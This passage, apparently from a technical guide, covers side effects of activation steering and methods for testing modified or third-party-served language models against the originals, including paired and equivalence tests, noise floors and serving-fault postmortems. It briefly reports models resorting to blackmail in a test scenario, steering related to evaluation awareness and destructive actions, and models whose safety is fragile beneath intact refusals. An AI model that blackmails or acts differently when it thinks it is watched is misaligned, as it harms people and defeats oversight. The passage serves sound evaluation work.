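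Worse behavior after steering wouldn't prove that reduced awareness was the cause. A vector that large might also have disrupted the model in general, or it might have changed another trait, such as caution. Random vectors of equal length help to rule out general disruption, but they do little to rule out an effect on another trait, because a random vector barely overlaps with any particular direction.

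In a stream of 4,096 numbers, the cosine similarity between a random direction and a fixed one typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A random vector of length 10 moves the state by about 0.16 along the direction for caution. A vector of the same length made from real prompts, with a cosine similarity of −0.3 to that direction, would move the state by −3, almost 20 times as far. If random vectors do nothing, this shows that the direction matters, but not that evaluation awareness is the reason.

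Vectors from unrelated pairs of real prompts are a harder test. According to gentic.news, a site that publishes AI-written summaries, researchers tried Anthropic's approach on the open-weight model GLM-5 in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. Vectors about unrelated subjects, such as where objects sit on a shelf, changed the blackmail rate as much as vectors about evaluations. If that result holds, the change in blackmail can't be attributed to evaluation awareness. Awareness could still have an effect, because the two kinds of vector could change the same behavior through different mechanisms.

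A vector's effect can also be the opposite of what its name suggests. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering toward positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while steering toward negative emotions made them less common.

### Limiting the side effects

The simplest remedy is to lower the steering strength. Llama's unsafe responses rose much faster than the strength did, so halving it from 1.0 to 0.5 removed almost all of the increase. If every effect were proportional to strength, halving it would halve both the harm and the benefit. The dose law for ablations likewise holds only within a limited range. But a low enough strength may do too little to be useful. With a 1-point limit on lost accuracy, Raj found no usable strength for 32 of the 56 combinations.

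*Conditional steering* adds the vector only when the model's state meets a condition, such as the presence of a harmful request. In the method that Panuganti describes, a second vector detects whether the condition is met. If the detection is correct, other inputs go through the unmodified model. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that one conditional method for strengthening refusals misclassified math problems as malicious requests, and the model failed every problem. AlphaSteer's own method computes the added vector from the current state, under a constraint that keeps the vector close to zero on harmless prompts. The steered model scored nearly the same as the original on ordinary tasks.

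A third approach removes the part of the vector that causes the side effect. In the two-number example, subtracting the part of (1, 0) that lies along the uncertainty direction leaves (0.64, 0.48). Adding this vector doesn't change the uncertainty score, but it raises brevity by only 0.64 per unit of strength. When Li and colleagues removed the refusal direction from their vectors this way, the effect on unsafe answers shrank by only 11–25% on average. Refusals may depend on several directions, and later layers can bring back what the subtraction removed.

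Li and Kasneci instead trained a direction to subtract, leaving the model's weights unchanged. They aimed to restore refusals without changing the steered answers much or adding false refusals. The table gives average rates of unsafe responses at a strength of 1, including responses to requests worded to get past refusals.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered with the repaired vector |
|---|---|---|---|
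| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 2.3% |

The repaired vectors kept between 88% (Qwen2.5-14B) and 113% (Llama) of the intended effect. Qwen2.5-7B became safer than it was without steering, which is welcome but still a change in behavior. The limit on false refusals was essential. When Li and Kasneci dropped it for one of Llama's vectors, false refusals rose to 13 points above the unsteered rate.

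Steering can also act on a few attention heads instead of the whole stream. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran a model on a prompt such as a request for prose, replaced one head's output with that head's output on a request for verse, and measured how much more likely a reply in verse became. They then steered only the heads with the largest effect. When they steered few heads, choosing them this way worked better than choosing them with linear probes. They judged whether the answers showed the intended trait, stayed on topic and read fluently, so it is unclear whether steering fewer heads also protects math, factual accuracy or refusals.

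## Testing a modified model against the original

Companies that serve released models to paying customers use the developer's weights but their own hardware, software and numerical precision. These choices could change a model's behavior, just as rounding a cache or skipping a layer could. Customers reach the model through an *API*, which takes a prompt and returns an answer, so they can't inspect the computation. Several groups have tested the companies' copies against the originals, and the faults they caught and missed are useful to anyone who modifies a frozen model.

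### Comparing samples of text

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested 31 copies of four Llama models that nine companies served in the summer of 2024. Earlier audits had mostly checked accuracy on short questions. Gao and colleagues compared samples of longer text, because a copy can keep the same most likely answers while the rest of its output distribution changes.

They collected about ten answers per prompt from the original model and from the copy. For any two answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions where the text matched. If S is the average count, then

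distance = S(original, original) + S(copy, copy) − 2 × S(original, copy)

Suppose two answers from the original model match at 12 positions on average. If the copy behaves identically, two of its answers also match at 12 positions on average, as does a pair with one answer from each model, so the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If the copy's answers match each other at 20 positions on average but match the original's at only 11, the distance is 12 + 20 − (2 × 11) = 10. Real samples rarely give exactly 0, even when the two models behave identically, so in trials with known changes, Gao and colleagues compared samples from the original with each other 1,000 times to see how large the distance gets by chance.

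Those trials included 4-bit and 8-bit weights and hidden watermarks, and the median detection rate was 77.4%. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from full-precision weights, so the audit accepted a copy that matched either.

The test flagged 11 of the 31 copies. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, was. A large distance doesn't mean a copy is worse, though. On coding problems, distance explained only 39% of the variation in how much the copies' accuracy differed from the original's.

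Many newer audits look for a cheaper model that a provider has secretly swapped in. *KBF* (2026) reports catching all 155 such swaps without rejecting any of 16 genuine copies. Modified copies of the right model are harder to catch. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the method in *IMMACULATE* (2026) detected 42–99% of requests that went to a swapped model but only 1.3–10.3% of those that went to an FP8 version. Even at 1.3%, an auditor who checks 300 independent requests has a 98% chance of at least one detection (1 − 0.987^300).

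Detection also depends on the prompt. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) detected a 4-bit copy in 42% of answers to a prompt with many plausible answers. With a more predictable prompt, it detected the copy in 6% of answers, barely above the false alarm rate of about 5%.

### Checking when a model calls a tool

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, tests other companies' copies on tool calls, which are requests to another program. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each vendor and compares the results with Moonshot's own API. One measure is the share of calls in a valid format. The other, F1, measures whether the copy calls a tool on the same requests:

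F1 = 2 × (requests where both call a tool) / (official API's calls + vendor's calls)

The table shows some results for one Kimi K2 model in November 2025. The official API made 1,274 calls, all of them valid.

| Copy | Calls | F1 | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 80% or more | 100% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 80% or more | 76.0% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |

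A format check alone would have passed Groq's copy, and F1 alone would have passed vLLM's.

An earlier vLLM run produced only 218 valid calls, compared with 1,286 from the official API. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces most of the failures to the prompt. The software had left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of answering it. The software also garbled some empty messages and rejected valid calls whose labels had an unexpected format. After repairs, F1 rose to 83.6%.

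Many calls were still invalid, partly because the model called tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's own API blocks such calls with an extra component, so its results don't come from the model alone. A test that isolates the effect of an intervention should compare the modified model with the same model in the same software, with only the intervention switched off.

Moonshot has since added more tests. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that wrong sampling settings caused many of the odd scores users reported, so the new version checks those settings first. It also includes competition math problems with long answers, to expose cache faults and rounding damage that don't show up in short tests. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

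### Faults that ordinary evaluations missed

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three serving faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025:

- A routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer prompts. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour.
- A wrong setting occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should have been rare, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
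- A fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes dropped the most likely one. This happened only with certain batch sizes (the number of requests processed together) and model configurations.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also acknowledged relying too much on noisy evaluations.

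A small share of bad requests is hard to see in an average. Suppose the wrong servers lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. With 0.8% of requests affected, overall accuracy would fall by 0.16 points. A test of 1,000 questions with 80% accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so it could not reliably detect that drop. But the routing tended to send a user's later messages to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than average. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message.

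A model can get a plausible score even when its computation is severely damaged. The blog post *KV Cache is More Robust Than You Think in Large Language Models* discusses a bug that made serving software read the KV cache from the wrong places in memory. The affected model still solved 75% of GSM8K's math problems, compared with 85% normally. Someone who didn't know the normal score could easily have accepted 75%.

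### Comparing the original with itself

A tester also needs to know the *noise floor*, which is the difference a test finds between two runs of the unmodified model. Moonshot measured it by running its own API several times. For Kimi K2 Thinking, F1 averaged only 76%, so Moonshot accepted vendors that scored above 73%.

That floor is surprisingly high. If each run made about 1,958 tool calls, as one official run did, an F1 of 76% means the two runs had about 1,488 calls in common. Each run then made about 470 calls that the other didn't, so about 940 of the 4,000 decisions differed with no change to the model.

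Much of this variation comes from sampling. Suppose the original model refuses a request 60% of the time. If it is run twice, there is a 24% chance that it refuses the first time and answers the second, which looks like a refusal flip. Running each prompt several times on both models gives an estimate of how often each one refuses, which is more informative than a single answer.

A tester can remove sampling noise by always taking the most likely token, but the output can still vary because computers round after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 100 + 0.4 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that in fast software, the order of additions depends partly on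 the shape of the batch. The same prompt can therefore produce different text when it is run alone than when it is batched with other requests.

Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied, but ties are fairly common. Felicio found that the top two tokens had exactly equal scores at a median of 1.16% of steps when models computed their scores in a common 16-bit format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that accuracy and answer length varied across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, even without sampling. The variation was larger in reasoning models, and 32-bit arithmetic almost eliminated differences in the top token's probability. Software can also keep the order of additions fixed, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes systems that do this and produce identical outputs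 whatever the batch.

Judge models add errors of their own. Suppose the original model refuses all 500 requests in two runs, wording its refusals differently each time, and the judge mistakes 3% of refusals for answers. The judge labels about 485 responses as refusals in the first run, then labels about 15 of those same requests as answered in the second. The tester records a 3% flip rate even though the model refused every request. People who don't know which model wrote each response should therefore check the apparent flips and a sample of the unchanged cases.

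### A paired test, step by step

In a *paired test*, both models receive the same prompts, and the tester compares their results prompt by prompt. This removes the variation that comes from giving one model harder questions. The examples above suggest the following procedure:

1. Fix the prompts, system prompt, sampling settings, maximum answer length, software version and hardware. Check that both models receive exactly the same tokens, since a missing marker can do more damage than the intervention.
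2. Run the original at least twice under the conditions expected in use, including different batch sizes. Record the noise floor separately for each measure, because a model can be steady on math and erratic on refusals.
3. Choose tolerances before running the modified model. For example, an operator might allow refusal flips to exceed the noise floor by 1 percentage point, and false refusals to rise by 2. The tolerances determine how many prompts the test needs.
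4. Compare distributions and decisions. Feed both models the same text to measure total variation and token flips, then let each write its own answers. Count gains and losses separately.
5. Test each behavior that matters. Include written answers as well as multiple choice, instructions that software can check, and harmful requests in both plain and adversarial wording. Add harmless requests that sound dangerous, and save the model's probabilities to measure calibration.
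6. Test long interactions, including conversations that pause and resume.

The last step matters because some faults appear only after a model has been running for a while. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a March 2026 bug in Claude Code. The software was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared reasoning on every later turn too, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

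The choice of tests matters as well. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the length of Claude Code's answers, after weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

A test that finds no significant difference may simply be too small to detect one. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 50 refusals and gained 44 on 520 harmful requests. The net loss was 6, or 1.2 percentage points. For paired results like these, the standard error of the change is approximately

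√(losses + gains) / requests = √94 / 520 = 1.9 percentage points

The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 4.8 points to a rise of 2.5. It includes zero, so the change isn't statistically significant. But the true change could still be a loss of almost 5 points, which an operator might find unacceptable.

An *equivalence test* requires evidence that any difference is small. The tester chooses a tolerance, such as 2 points in either direction, and accepts the modified model only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. The usual version uses a 90% interval, which gives at most a 5% chance of accepting a model whose true difference is at or beyond the tolerance. Here that interval runs from a fall of 4.2 points to a rise of 1.9, so the result is inconclusive. If the true refusal rates were equal and 18% of decisions still changed, the test would need about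 3,900 requests to have an 80% chance of passing.

A modified model can refuse as often as the original even if many individual decisions have changed, so the number of changed decisions needs a separate limit. Gao and colleagues tested for differences, and their test missed some known changes in the trials, so the 20 served copies they didn't flag may not match the original.

### How much zero flips can prove

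Suppose a tester finds no refusal flips at all. If the true flip rate is p and the n refusals are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing this result is approximately

p = 3 / n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Refusals tested, with no flips | 95% upper bound on the flip rate |
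|---|---|
| 20 | 15% |
| 63 | 4.8% |
| 520 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The approximation is slightly too high for small samples. The exact bounds are 13.9% for 20 refusals and 4.6% for 63. Either way, the 20 prompts that the cache diagnostic normally uses to compare scales can help find a large problem but can't rule out a moderate one.

The bound on the flip rate depends on how many requests the original refused, not how many the tester sent. If the original refuses 328 of 520 requests, zero flips gives a bound of 0.9%, not 0.6%. Rewording the same request adds little information. If 520 prompts consist of 52 requests in ten similar versions each, the results may be worth little more than 52 independent ones, which would give a bound of nearly 6%. The bound also covers only requests like those in the test, so zero flips on plainly worded requests doesn't rule out flips on adversarial ones.

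A rate of 0.6% can still matter at scale. Among a million harmful requests that the original would refuse, it would mean 6,000 answers.

### What an exact guarantee covers

Speculative decoding needs less of this testing because its output distribution provably matches the full model's. In the earlier example, the full model gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the draft model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The full model accepts every A the draft proposes (60% of tokens) and three quarters of the Bs (30% of tokens), then replaces the remaining 10% with A. The final output is 70% A and 30% B, as in the full model.

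Individual answers can still differ, because two samples from the same distribution usually do.

The guarantee depends on correct code. Suppose a coding mistake makes the software draw from the full model's ordinary probabilities after each rejection, instead of always choosing A. It would then produce A 67% of the time (0.6 + 0.1 × 0.7) and B 33%. The text would still look fluent, and an accuracy test might not reveal the error. Anthropic's third fault in 2025 was also an error in choosing tokens, and the model's weights were fine.

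Speculative decoding checks several tokens in one pass, which can change the order of additions, so rounding may still flip a near-tie between tokens. The proof also shows only that the output matches the model that does the checking. If that model has a rounded cache or missing layers, speculative decoding reproduces the altered behavior.

### Safe answers from a fragile model

Even if two models refuse all the same requests, one may be much closer to answering them. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by training altered versions of three small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The altered versions refused direct harmful requests at least as reliably as the originals. Neither requests worded to get past refusals nor a classifier that read the models' internal states revealed a consistent difference.

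The researchers then made small, targeted changes to those states while the models ran. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer.

| Model | Original, after the change | Altered version, after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48% | 82% |

Random changes of the same size produced harmful answers on at most 12% of prompts. The altered versions therefore had a specific weakness that ordinary tests didn't detect.

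Jiang and colleagues trained these models' weights to have the weakness, so the models weren't frozen. The results show that a gap between behavior and internal robustness is possible, but they don't show that skipping layers or rounding a cache creates one. Another limitation is that the harmfulness ratings came from a judge model. In a small survey of five released models, none of the four with ordinary or strengthened safety training showed a large gap. The clearest sign of a gap was in Qwen2.5-7B, which gave harmful answers to 16 of 60 prompts after a targeted change and 8 after a random one.

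One intervention on a frozen model might use up some of the safety margin without causing any refusal flips, and a second might then push the model past it. An engineer who plans to combine a rounded cache with a steering vector should therefore test the two together, even if each passes alone. Measuring the margin requires access to the model's internal states, which API customers don't have.
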